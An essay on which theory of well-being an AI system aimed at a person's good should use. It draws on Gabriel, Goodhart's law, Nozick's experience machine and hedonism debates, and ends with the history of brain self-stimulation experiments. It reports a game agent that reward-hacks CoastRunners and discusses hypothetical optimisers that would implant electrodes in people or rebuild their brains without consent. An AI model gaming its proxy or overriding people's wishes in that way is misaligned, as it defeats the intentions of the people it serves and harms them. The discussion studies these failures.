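# What an AI system should aim at when it aims at a person's good: the person's own interest, objective goods, or both

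## What a system needs to be told about a person's good

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is what is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. "Welfare" and "a person's good" mean the same thing. Money, medicine and sleep are good for people because of what they lead to, while pleasure and friendship may be good for people even when they lead to nothing else. Philosophers disagree about what well-being consists of, and in particular about whether anything can be good for a person who takes no interest in it. This disagreement matters in practice to anyone building a machine to promote well-being, because they must give the machine an answer, or something that can serve as one, before it can act.

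An AI system asked to make a person's life go well can act on that request only by ranking some outcomes above others. Its well-being specification is whatever produces the ranking, which may be a written statement, a formula, or the system's training signal. If developers write nothing down, the system still has an implicit specification that comes from its training data.

Some researchers have hoped to avoid the problem by having a system infer people's goals from their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) replies that someone must still decide whose behaviour the system learns from. The method also faces a technical difficulty because many different goals fit the same behaviour. A woman who runs every morning may enjoy running, want to live long, or dread her doctor. If she breaks her ankle, a system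 planning the following month for her needs to be told which of these reasons is hers.

### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Most specifications use a proxy for well-being, a measurable stand-in such as clicks or reported satisfaction. A proxy can be good evidence of how someone is doing and still be a bad thing to maximise. This is the point of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

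Suppose a system plans a woman's week and scores each plan by the mark out of ten that she gives the week on Sunday evening. The mark is M = W + e, where W is how well the week really went and e is everything else that moves the mark, such as her mood at that moment or what she had come to expect. Among the dozen plans she might have drawn up herself, e is perhaps half a point either way, and the plan with the highest mark is usually a good one. If the system instead searches ten million plans, a few of them will contain a compliment timed for just before she gives the mark, or a week of warnings that everything will go wrong, and in those plans e adds three or four points. The best weeks differ from one another in W by much less than that, so the plan with the highest M will probably have a large e and may well have a mediocre W. The proxy is no worse than before, but the wider search has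 reached the plans where its error is greatest.

Gabriel cites an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. It went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He warns that maximising even an almost correct proxy can be disastrous by the standard people care about. As a partial remedy, he mentions systems that do not seek the single highest score, such as a "quantilizer", which treats all outcomes in a top tier as equally good. Such a system optimises the proxy less aggressively, but someone still has to specify what makes an outcome good.

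### Where well-being stands among the targets for alignment

Well-being is only one of the things a system might aim at. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, describes six possible aims, mostly for the case of one person and one agent, and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | What the agent does | A difficulty Gabriel raises |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly the golden touch he asked for |
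| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | People can intend foolish or harmful things |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Behaviour also reflects ignorance, addiction and resignation to a poor lot |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Full information is compatible with wanting to harm oneself |
| Interest or well-being | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Something can be in her interest and still wrong others |
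| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | People disagree about which values, and about who should choose them |

Gabriel favours the last row, in the form of principles that combine elements of the others. But if the instruction is itself "make this person's life go well", even a system that aims at the first or second row also needs the fifth, because it has to know what a good life for her would be.

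The rows are also less separate than they look in the table. How much the targets differ depends on which theory of well-being is true. Serving a person's preferences is nearly the same as serving her well-being if her good is just getting what she wants, but very different if friendship is good for her whether or not she wants it.

### Four theories and one ordinary life

Take a retired schoolteacher who gardens, eats with friends on Fridays and is writing a history of her town. She enjoys most of this, and it is roughly the retirement she wanted.

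Hedonism is the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad for her in itself. A hedonist judges her life by how it feels to her, and counts the garden and the friends as good because, and to the extent that, she enjoys them. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known modern hedonist, measured the value of each experience by how intense it is and how long it lasts.

According to desire theory, her good is getting what she wants, or what she would want under better conditions, such as having fuller information. A desire theorist counts the same garden and friends as part of her good, but only because she wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* links the theory's current dominance to welfare economics. Pleasure is hard to measure, but people's choices reveal their preferences, which economists can rank.

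An objective list theorist holds that several things are good for the schoolteacher whether or not she wants them. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker defends a list of five: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. She does well on all five. A hybrid theorist holds that her good depends on both her attitudes and the worth of their objects. In one common version, friendship and achievement benefit her only if she enjoys or wants them. She does, so the hybrid theorist agrees that her life is going well.

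So on all four theories, a system should leave her more or less alone. To separate the theories, we have to change the example. Hooker imagines an amateur sleuth who spends her last five years on the case of a missing child and dies believing, wrongly, that she has solved it. Suppose, similarly, that the schoolteacher's book rests on a forged deed and she never finds out. A hedonist must hold that she has lost nothing, because her experiences are the same as they would have been. A desire theorist holds that she has lost something, since she wanted to write a true history, not to have the experience of writing one. A list theorist holds that she has less knowledge and less achievement than she supposed. A hybrid theorist will say that she took real pleasure in an achievement that did not exist.

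List theorists also disagree about what belongs on the list. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, while Hooker argues that living a morally good life is not an element of well-being. Fletcher deliberately leaves open the relative importance of his six goods. That is acceptable in a philosophy article, but a system needs to weigh these goods to choose between an evening with friends and an evening on the book, and its training will set the weights if nobody specifies them.

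### Why the theories part at the extremes

Gabriel describes the disagreement about well-being as relatively narrow, and this seems right for lives like the schoolteacher's. People tend to want what they think is worthwhile and to enjoy getting what they want. Pleasure, satisfied desire and the goods on the usual lists therefore rise and fall together, so a system could use any of them as a rough guide to the rest.

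But that correlation holds among the lives people actually lead, and Goodhart's law applies to correlations of this kind. A system that maximises one of the quantities looks for the option where that quantity is highest, and the others may not be high there.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia* describes a thought experiment in which a soul waiting to be born may choose either a fulfilling human life of eighty years or the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels some faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the value of a pleasure grows with its intensity and duration. If, for illustration, a human year contains 100 units of pleasure and an oyster year 0.01, the human life is worth 8,000 units and the oyster's life is worth more after 800,000 years. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster could live, although some accept that a long enough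 oyster life would be better. No real person has ever faced this choice, so a formula that multiplies intensity by duration could serve for ordinary decisions without anyone noticing this implication. A powerful optimiser is more likely to reach cases where it matters.

Each theory has its own version of this trouble. A system that optimises for pleasure, as hedonism suggests, will tend to favour devices that produce pleasure directly. A system that follows desire theory may satisfy the most desires with the least effort by cultivating ones that are easy to satisfy. A system given a plain objective list could fill a person's life with excellent things that mean nothing to them.

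### The interest requirement

Many philosophers think this last outcome cannot be what a good life is. They accept some form of what may be called the interest requirement:

*Something is good in itself for a person only if she has a favouring attitude towards it, or would have one under suitable conditions.*

A favouring attitude is any positive stance, such as wanting, liking, enjoying, valuing or endorsing. The case for the requirement rests largely on examples. *Internalism and Prudential Value* (Hawkins, 2019) describes Samia, a newspaper writer whose acquaintances say that writing is good for her in itself. Samia takes no pleasure in writing and sees no value in it. It leaves her depressed and drained, and she does it to earn a living. Given these facts, Hawkins finds it very hard to believe that the acquaintances are right.

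The words "only if" make the interest requirement a necessary condition. A thing that fails it is not part of the person's good, but a thing that meets it may still be worthless to her. Subjectivists make the stronger claim that the right sort of attitude is also sufficient, and that the attitude is what *makes* the thing good. Fletcher quotes the philosopher David Sobel's phrase that desire "grounds, not merely tracks" a person's good. If someone wants above all to count blades of grass, a subjectivist has to say that counting is good for her, at least if her desire is of the right sort. Someone who accepts only the interest requirement can say that counting meets one necessary condition but may fail another.

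The interest requirement excludes from a system's specification any candidate goods that don't interest the person, but it doesn't give the system anything to maximise. Subjectivism does, because a developer who accepts it can try to measure the person's attitudes and add them up.

Desire theories satisfy the requirement, and so do hybrid theories on which something benefits a person only if she enjoys or desires it. An objective list theory that ignores attitudes violates it. Hedonism may also violate it. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul. If pleasure comes to him anyway, a hedonist must count it as good for him, although he does not want it.

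The usual source for the requirement is the philosopher Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986), which argues that nothing is valuable in itself for a person unless it is connected with something that would attract him, or would if he were thinking rationally and knew the relevant facts. Railton calls a theory "intolerably alienated" if it allows someone's good to leave him wholly unmoved. The proviso about being rational and informed means that something can count as good for a person who feels no pull towards it today, provided that the lack of feeling comes from ignorance or confusion.

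Connie Rosati developed the idea at length in 1996. She holds that a thing can add to a person's good in itself only if the person is at least capable of caring about it, and she gives five arguments for some version of this view. She also worried that, under provisos like Railton's, the fully informed and rational version of a person might be so unlike her that its preferences would have no claim on her. Her own view, two-tier internalism, therefore has two requirements. First, the person would care about the thing for the sake of her actual self if she were under the improved conditions. Second, when thinking clearly in the ordinary way, she would care what she would want under those conditions. For an AI system, the second requirement would rule out serving an idealised model of the user whose preferences mean nothing to the user herself.

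Hawkins calls the requirement existence internalism about prudential value, and others call it internalism about a person's good. Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, traces an "alienation constraint" to Railton's sentences and uses "resonance constraint" only for Dale Dorsey's stricter version, which requires the person to value the very thing in question. Philosophers also disagree about how to word the requirement, and the disagreement matters most when a person receives goods she does not care about.

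The word "interest" has two senses. A person *takes* an interest in something when she has an attitude towards it, and *has* an interest in it when she stands to benefit from it, as a sleeping patient has an interest in the surgeon's being sober. Gabriel's fifth target concerns interests in the second sense, so a system could follow it faithfully while giving a person things she takes no interest in. According to the interest requirement, nothing is in her interest *in itself* unless she takes an interest in it, or would under suitable conditions. The surgeon's sobriety is not a counterexample, because it is good for the patient only as a means.

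### Lists and explanations

Fletcher also distinguishes enumerative theories of well-being, which specify which things are good for people, from explanatory theories, which explain why those things are good. This distinction bears on what a specification has to contain. He compares it to one in ethics, where the Ten Commandments list wrong acts and divine-command theory explains what makes any act wrong. On this scheme, hedonism and objective list theories are both enumerative, and hedonism is a list with one item. Desire theory is explanatory. It contains no list, but it includes a method for finding out what is good for someone, which is to find out what she desires.

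A list of goods might be enough for familiar situations, but a system that meets new ones will have to extend the list, and the items do not settle how. Suppose "friendship" is on the list and a man spends his evenings talking to a chatbot he is fond of, or "achievement" is on it and a student hands in an essay that an AI assistant largely wrote. Whether these cases count depends on what makes friendship and achievement good. A desire theorist would ask whether the man wants the company of a person or just conversation. A perfectionist, who explains the goods on the list by saying that they develop human nature, would ask whether the student exercised any ability in producing the essay. These questions can lead to different answers, but either gives the system a way to proceed. Without an explanation of why the listed goods are good, a system that learned from examples will still extrapolate,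 following whatever pattern the examples happened to share.

Fletcher does not think list theorists have to explain why the things on their lists are good. All explanation stops somewhere, he argues, and a desire theorist finds it no easier to say why satisfied desire is good than a list theorist does to say why friendship is. He adds that the explanatory reach of desire theory is also a weakness, since people desire all sorts of things and the theory counts too many of them as good for us. This is a fair philosophical defence of lists, but it does not help much with the chatbot and the essay, where the difficulty is that nobody can tell what falls under the list, rather than that the list lacks a foundation.

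Hedonists list only one good, pleasure, and can also explain what makes it good. According to the *Stanford Encyclopedia*, a complete hedonist position includes this explanation, which is that pleasure is good for people because it is pleasant. A hedonist can therefore apply the theory to situations nobody foresaw. If someone could measure pleasantness, hedonism would be the easiest of the four theories to turn into a quantity for a machine to maximise.

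## A machine told to maximise pleasure

Suppose that someone could measure pleasantness, with a scanner that reads it from a person's brain moment by moment. Write p(t) for how pleasant her experience is at time t, with negative numbers for unpleasant experience. If her life ends at time T, a hedonist in Bentham's tradition can write her well-being as

W = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) dt

or, in words, all the pleasure in her life minus all the displeasure. Displeasure is wider than pain. Alex Gregory notes in a handbook chapter, *Hedonism* (2015), that nausea and an itch one cannot scratch are bad for people without being painful, so a system that subtracted only pain would score a nauseous afternoon at zero. The formula also needs its positive half. As Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, observe, a machine whose only goal was to minimise human suffering could reach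 it by painlessly killing everyone.

### How the formula leads to an electrode

How pleasant an experience is presumably depends on what is happening in the brain at the time. A morning in the garden therefore affects p(t) only through a chain of causes: the retired schoolteacher goes outside, light and scent reach her, she recognises the roses she planted, and her brain responds. Only the last step appears in the formula, so anything else that produced the same response would get the same score. A system that maximises W would favour the garden only if it were the easier or more reliable way to produce that response.

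A powerful system told to maximise a person's pleasure would replace her ordinary pleasures with direct stimulation of her brain. Ordinary pleasures take preparation, depend on the weather and other people, and fade. Suppose that on a scale up to 10, a good day contains two hours at 6, ten hours at 3 and four hours at 1, for a total of 46. A device that holds her pleasure at 9 for the same sixteen hours produces 144. An hour in the garden at 3 gives her six units less than an hour on the device, so the system would drop the garden, and the Friday dinners and the book for the same reason. It would keep only what prolongs her life, such as feeding her and monitoring her heart. After that, it could increase her total pleasure only by extending her life further or by altering her brain so that it can sustain more than 9.

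The example assumes that the pleasure does not wear off and that the device does not shorten her life. If the effect faded within a week, the best plan might mix stimulation with gardening. Whether a real brain would respond this way is a clinical question. The example also assumes that the system can install such a device. A system that could only make suggestions would go on recommending walks and dinners, and nobody would be able to tell from its behaviour what its goal implied.

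The scanner makes no errors, so Goodhart's law does not explain this result, though it did explain the problem with the Sunday mark out of ten. If hedonism is true, the schoolteacher on the device has the best life open to her. Someone who dislikes the result has to find fault with hedonism or with this way of adding pleasures up.

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, defends hedonism but rejects measuring well-being by simply adding up pleasures. He is answering the old objection that hedonism is a philosophy for swine. Fred Feldman illustrates the objection with Porky, a man who spends many years in a pigsty enjoying sex with the pigs and has no friends, no other pleasures and no interesting knowledge. Porky does not seem to have much well-being, however long he carries on. Bramble argues that the pleasures of love and learning are more pleasurable than they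 appear when we introspect, because they build up slowly and our minds are on something else while we have them. He also holds that purely repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves to how well a life goes as a whole. On his view, one life is better than another in some respect only if it contains a kind of pleasure that the other lacks, or the same kind to a higher degree, or if the other contains a kind or degree of pain that it lacks.

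This solves the problem of the long-lived oyster, since the oyster's faint pleasure counts only once. In Bramble's example, Mary enjoys the same coffee every morning. But he has to say that after a while the enjoyment helps her only by relaxing her or keeping her going until something new turns up. Since he treats pain the same way, the hundredth identical migraine would also do her no further harm in itself, which is much harder to believe.

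His view would not rule out the device either. If stimulation could produce every kind of pleasure, a system that followed his view would take her through all of them, each at its most intense, rather than repeat a single experience. After that, living longer would add nothing to her well-being.

### Four versions of the machine

Philosophers discussed such devices before anyone thought of them as goals for an AI. In *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics* (1973), J. J. C. Smart imagined a bald man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time stimulating himself with the electrodes. Smart did not want human planning to culminate in this kind of life, but he granted that the man is contented and enjoys himself. He suggested that we hesitate to call the man *happy* because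 the word also expresses some approval of the life in question. If he is right, "make him happy" and "maximise his pleasure" are different instructions. A scanner that could measure the man's pleasure could not check whether his life merits approval.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), supplies whole experiences instead of bare pleasure. The user floats in a tank and has the experience of writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick lets everyone else plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after them. He thinks we would still have reasons to refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them, we want to be a certain kind of person, and we want contact with a reality that people did not make. The argument against hedonism has two premises. The first is that if hedonism is true, no life is better for a person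 than the most pleasant one the machine could give her. The second is that some less pleasant lives outside the machine would be better for her. People's stated choices are only evidence for the second premise, since a mother might refuse for her children's sake while believing that the machine would be better for her.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a superintelligence told to make us happy might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. It might achieve its goal even better by copying us into computers and running a minute of ecstasy over and over. Bostrom calls this "perverse instantiation", which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a way that defeats the intentions of the people who set it. One objection is that a superintelligence would surely understand that we meant something else. Bostrom replies that it may well understand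 this, but its goal is to make us happy, not to do what its programmers meant. He is right about a system whose goal is a fixed formula. A system that aimed to do what the speaker intended would not implant the electrodes, but it would still have to work out what sort of life the speaker had in mind.

Muehlhauser and Helm, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, ask what happens when a machine's goal has to be precise. They imagine the machine as a genie with unlimited power that takes every instruction literally. The neuroscience they cite describes pleasure as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations, rather than a sensation itself. If the instructions use this definition, the machine could apply the maximum gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that only one experience, such as lying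 still on the ground, receives it. If the instructions define pleasure as any reward signal, the machine could fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each raising its signal to the highest possible number. They conclude from our dislike of such worlds that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

A hedonist about well-being can accept that conclusion. People value many things besides their own well-being, and Gregory distinguishes hedonism as a theory of what is good for a person from the broader claim that only pleasure has value. The schoolteacher gets nothing out of the trillions of tiny minds, so if the question is what is good for her, the relevant case is the rebuilt brain.

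In an earlier blog post, *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, Muehlhauser tried to support the thought experiment with neuroscience. He asks readers whether they would let scientists connect them to a machine for maximal lifelong pleasure and launch them into deep space, where nobody could interfere. He reports that most people decline. He then argues that wanting and liking depend on partly separate brain processes. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as before, while mice with raised dopamine work harder for sweet food without showing more liking for it. This is decent evidence that people want things other than pleasure, but it does not show whether getting those things is good for them. One commenter on the post also pointed out that a thorough engineer would stimulate the wanting as well.

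### What is wrong with these lives

The four cases differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to know what people are reacting to.

| Case | Contact with reality | Activity | Consent | Interest beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart's operator | Not deceived, but his pleasures are not about anything | Works a switch | Yes | Yes |
| Nozick's machine | Deceived about almost everything | Only seems to act | Yes, at the start | Yes, if experiences are all she wants |
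| Bostrom's electrodes | Not deceived | None | No | No |
| Muehlhauser and Helm's rebuilt brain | Enjoys something real: she is lying on the ground | None | No | No |

Consent is the easiest to set aside. Operating on someone against her will wrongs her, but the result could still be good for her, as when a vaccination she refused saves her life. Bramble draws the same distinction when he says that hedonism does not permit anyone to force pleasures on people. Developers would therefore have to state a rule about consent among the rules for how a system may act, in addition to the well-being specification. Smart's operator and Nozick's volunteer both consent, yet many people still find something missing from their lives.

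The obvious explanation for our reluctance to enter Nozick's machine seems to be that we value contact with reality. Hedonists usually reply that plugging in would be best for us and that we hesitate for other reasons, such as fear of technology, a bias towards the status quo, or doubt that the machine will work. Bramble doubts that this explains all of our reluctance. He points out that many people would happily enter a communal machine with their friends, or enter Nozick's alone if they had nobody outside. This suggests to him that what they mind is separation from other people, and he thinks a hedonist can explain why. The pleasures of love are among the greatest, and in real life they require someone who loves us. People who fake affection, even skilled actors, get the timing and the gestures slightly wrong for years on end, and we feel less pleasure as a result even if we never find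 out. A machine with nobody else in it would have the same problem, so life in it would be less pleasant than it sounds.

Bramble concedes that if a machine could work out how a loving person behaves, it would be best to plug in. This is a large concession here, because a system much better than we are at predicting people might manage this, and one that can act on the brain directly does not need to imitate anyone's behaviour. His reply therefore covers only machines with limited abilities, and Bostrom was worried about more capable ones.

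Bramble also offers a cleaner test, a machine that calculates every experience you would have had outside it and gives you exactly those. The two lives contain the same pleasures and differ only in contact with reality and in whether you do anything. Bramble thinks it makes no difference to your well-being which one you get, though he accepts that others will disagree. Anyone who thought the schoolteacher lost something because her book rested on a forged deed will think she loses far more in this machine.

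His verdict rests on the experience requirement, the view that nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it changes what her experiences are like. Bramble defends this view by considering fame after death. If fame could benefit someone without affecting her experience, it could do so after she died, and Van Gogh's posthumous success would have made his life much less unfortunate, which it did not. Bramble acknowledges that this argument will not persuade people who think posthumous success helps a little, and Gregory wonders whether the experience requirement is so close to hedonism that only hedonists will accept it.

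### The woman who refuses and the woman who loves it

The remaining fault is the person's lack of interest in the pleasure. Suppose the schoolteacher is offered the device. She understands what it does and believes that it works, but she refuses because she wants her garden and her friends and sees nothing attractive in years of bliss about nothing in particular. According to the interest requirement, those years would not be good for her in themselves, provided that she would still see nothing in them under suitable conditions. But another commenter on Muehlhauser's post suspected that the word "machine" makes people picture a morphine pump. If that is why she refuses, a better-informed version of her might accept.

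Suppose the system connects her anyway, and a month later she loves the device. She wants the stimulation to continue and is horrified at the thought of going back. She now has the favouring attitude she lacked, and the wording of the requirement gives no reason to prefer her attitude in the garden to her attitude on the device. Meeting the requirement does not make the stimulation good for her, but a system that combined the requirement with the hedonic formula would have no remaining reason against the stimulation, even if it had made her love the device in order to meet the requirement.

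Rosati's two-tier version does somewhat better, because it also requires that the schoolteacher, as she is now, care what she would want under the improved conditions. Sitting in her garden, she has no reason to care what she would want after a month of stimulation, so her later enthusiasm cannot justify connecting her. It is less clear what Rosati's version implies after the month, because the concerns that count are then those of the woman on the device. Someone who still wants to claim that things are going badly for her will have to appeal to reality, activity or her earlier wishes.

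### Feelings and attitudes

Whether hedonism meets the interest requirement depends on what pleasure is. On a felt-quality theory, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, whatever the person thinks of it. On an attitudinal theory, it is a pleasure because she has a favourable attitude towards it. Bramble takes Chris Heathwood's to be the most sophisticated attitudinal theory. On Heathwood's theory, an experience is a pleasure if and only if, while it is occurring, the person wants it to be occurring, for its own sake.

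Most philosophers now favour attitudinal theories, mainly because pleasures feel so different from one another. Feldman compares the drowsy warmth of sunbathing with the pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day and finds no feeling that they share. Attitudinal theorists say that all they have in common is that we like them. Felt-quality theorists reply that this reverses the explanation, since we like the feeling of an orgasm because it is pleasurable and hate a headache because it is painful. Bramble adds that we are poor judges of our own experience. In an example he takes from Daniel Haybron, someone stops noticing a whining refrigerator and realises how unpleasant the noise had been only when the compressor stops. If we can miss that unpleasantness, we can also miss a feeling common to all pleasures.

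Other philosophers object to attitudinal theories by pointing to moods. An attitude is always about something, but *Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (2025) argues that some pleasant states, such as blissful meditation, are not about anything, even in a general way. Heathwood could perhaps answer that the meditator wants the bliss, so the attitude has an object even though the bliss does not. *Hedonism reconsidered — again* develops another view, that pleasure is a way of being aware of something good rather than a bare feeling or a liking. If that is right, the schoolteacher on the device would seem to be aware of something good whether or not it was there.

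Attitudinal hedonism meets the interest requirement by definition, because nothing is a pleasure for a person unless she favours it. But this does not protect the schoolteacher. The theory requires only that she like the present feeling while it lasts, and if the electrode works at all, she will like it from the first second, whatever she said the day before. The theory also lets a system raise its score by changing what she wants instead of what she feels. Bramble observes that, on this theory, an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant would become a pleasure just because she came to want it. A system could therefore turn the pressure of the floor against her back into a pleasure by making her want it.

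Attitudinal hedonists define pleasure as experience that a person wants. Bramble argues that if her wants can change while her experience feels the same, they must allow her well-being to change without any change in how her life feels. This violates the experience requirement, which he thinks is the best reason to be a hedonist. A hedonist who accepts his argument has to adopt a felt-quality theory, which defines pleasure by how it feels, and can then no longer rely on the definition of pleasure to meet the interest requirement, that what is good for a person must appeal to her.

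### Pleasures that a person does not welcome

On a felt-quality theory, it seems possible to have a pleasure without wanting it. Fletcher's ascetic is one example, and Bramble uses two more to argue that the interest requirement is false. Tom, a grumpy old man in 1964, thinks the Beatles have no merit and corrupt the young. His wife keeps playing their records, and one day he is horrified to catch himself tapping his toes and enjoying a song. Dick, a retired colonel, has renounced love as weakness. His long-lost daughter comes back into his life, and he begins to feel close to her but sincerely wishes he did not. Bramble thinks Tom's enjoyment makes his life better in one respect, even if the episode as a whole is bad for him, and that Dick's new feelings could be the best thing that ever happens to him.

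Dick's case is stronger, because Bramble stipulates that every part of him is opposed. Tom is tapping his toes and humming, which looks very much like liking the song, so he may have two attitudes rather than none. But a reader who agrees that the feelings are good for Dick may be thinking of the daughter, or expecting him to change his mind. A better test would be a case in which the unwelcome pleasure had no worthwhile object and the person never did change his mind. The schoolteacher on the device could be such a case if she went on hating it, and then it seems much less obvious that the pleasure does her any good.

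Bramble also tries to explain why the requirement attracts people who should reject it. We say there is no point in giving someone peppermint ice cream if she doesn't like it, but he thinks this only means that it gives her no pleasure. We also rightly dislike forcing ways of life on people, and it is easy to confuse that dislike with the belief that people's attitudes determine what is good for them.

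Other philosophers instead try to show that felt-quality hedonism satisfies the requirement. Hawkins suggests that we involuntarily "welcome" every pleasure for as long as it lasts, at a lower level than our considered attitudes. Tom would then welcome the song while disapproving of it. But it is hard to say what this welcoming is. If it is an attitude, we need some reason to believe that it accompanies every pleasure. People with a rare condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain but are indifferent to it, and someone might similarly feel pleasure without liking it. If the welcoming is just another feeling, it does not connect the pleasure to anything the person cares about, and she could be as indifferent to it as to the pleasure.

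The philosopher Willem van der Deijl has argued that pleasures are feelings that feel good, and that a feeling that feels good must be attractive to the person who has it, at least as a feeling. The argument is circular if "feels good" means that she likes the feeling, and if it means that the feeling is in fact a good one to have, it doesn't follow that she likes it.

Some hedonists would accept that second meaning. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*, Rawlette describes goodness as a quality of conscious experience that we are directly acquainted with when we feel pleasure. If she is right, it hardly matters whether Dick approves. Carlsmith, in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, rejects arguments that rely on such direct access to the goodness of pleasure. It does seem possible for someone to be certain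 that they are having a feeling and still wonder whether it is good for them.

A hedonist can also weaken the interest requirement. Someone who loves learning may be too ill with flu to care about the article she has just read, but it would be odd to say that she is alienated from what she learned. So perhaps it is enough if a person favours that *kind* of thing or, as Rosati holds, is capable of caring about it. Pleasure easily meets this weaker requirement. Nearly everyone likes pleasure in general, and the ascetic needs self-discipline only because he would otherwise pursue it. Critics may feel that the requirement is now too weak, since almost anyone could come to care about chess, yet chess is not good in itself for people who are bored by it and always will be.

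On the looser reading, the pleasure from the device meets the requirement however firmly the schoolteacher refuses it, because she too likes pleasure in general. Requiring Hawkins's welcoming response would have the same effect, because that response would begin when the current did. Each of these repairs makes felt-quality hedonism compatible with the interest requirement by making the requirement rule out less. Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory has to allow people to be alienated from their own good to some extent. Even if that is true, a designer who adopted the requirement to keep people off the device needs a version based on what they care about over time, not only on what they like at the moment.

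### Counting what the pleasure is about

Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, gives pleasure a central but different role in well-being. He holds that if a person is disposed to take pleasure in something, that thing is good for her in itself, over and above the pleasure. To take pleasure in something is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares merely caused pleasant feelings in someone, he would not be taking pleasure in solar flares.

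Pallies illustrates this with violinists at a party who are too absorbed in playing to notice whether anyone is listening. One is a beginner who delights in the idea of an attentive audience. Pallies holds that if the guests are listening, this is very good for her, even though she never finds out. Another is a diva who takes attention for granted and hates the thought of being ignored. It does her little good if the guests listen, but it is very bad for her if they don't. Both women want an attentive audience, so Pallies concludes that a theory of well-being has to distinguish pleasure in getting what one wants from displeasure in not getting it.

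Pallies also holds that approval without pleasure is not enough. Eva believes that her walks through the park are good for her, because her parents always said so, and she values them, but she has never felt any pleasure in connection with them. He thinks she would lose nothing if she gradually stopped valuing them.

The theory easily explains what is missing from Nozick's machine. The user takes pleasure in a novel and a friendship that do not exist, so she has the pleasure but none of the other goods. The electrode is worse in this respect, because the pleasure it produces need not be about anything. Pallies is confident that pleasure is also good in itself, but unsure whether it is good because of our attitudes. He offers a suggestion he calls highly speculative, that every pleasure represents itself, so that anyone who feels pleasure also takes pleasure in feeling it. If he were right,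 even unwelcome pleasures would include an attitude, and so would the pleasures of the device.

How much a system would learn from this depends on how it weighs pleasures against their objects, which Pallies does not specify. He contrasts his theory with a form of hedonism that Feldman describes, in which pleasure remains the only good but pleasure in something true counts ten times as much as pleasure in something false. On the figures used earlier, the schoolteacher's ordinary day rises from 46 to 460, while a day in Nozick's machine at 9 stays at 144, which is the ranking most people want. But the optimiser could instead rebuild her brain, as Muehlhauser and Helm describe, so that she takes the same intense pleasure in the fact that she is lying on the floor. Because she really is lying on the floor, that pleasure counts tenfold and the day scores 1,440.

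The same move works against hedonic subjectivism. If she is disposed to take pleasure in lying there, then lying there is good for her, and nobody has deceived her about it. Pallies says a subjectivist could exclude trivial objects of pleasure, though he would rather not. A system built on the amended theory would need to be told which objects are trivial.

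## Patients who could stimulate their own brains

The device that the schoolteacher refused is imaginary, but since the 1950s researchers have let animals and a few people switch on electrodes in their own brains. The work began when the psychologist James Olds was giving a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it wandered about an open field. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last burst.

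Olds and Milner's *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) reported that rats would press a lever to deliver current to their own brains, including to the septal area, deep in the middle of the forebrain. Some pressed for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a textbook figure based on Olds's 1956 article. Hungry rats often ignored food to keep pressing.

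Olds called these sites pleasure centres, though the rats could not report what they felt. He was less sure of that name by the end of his career. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, quote his final publication, from 1977, in which he left open whether the rewarding sites had anything like pleasure in common.

### Patients with a button

The best-known patient of Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, is B-19, a 24-year-old man with epilepsy, depression and a history of drug abuse. He was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to take part, and one of Heath's aims was to make him heterosexual. Heath put electrodes in several regions of his brain, including the septal area, and let him activate them with a button for limited periods. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*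 quotes Heath's figures. In one three-hour session B-19 stimulated his septal area 1,200 times, or about once every nine seconds, and on another occasion he did so 1,500 times. He protested whenever staff took the button away, but they took it anyway. Heath later stimulated him while he had sex with a woman whom Heath had paid.

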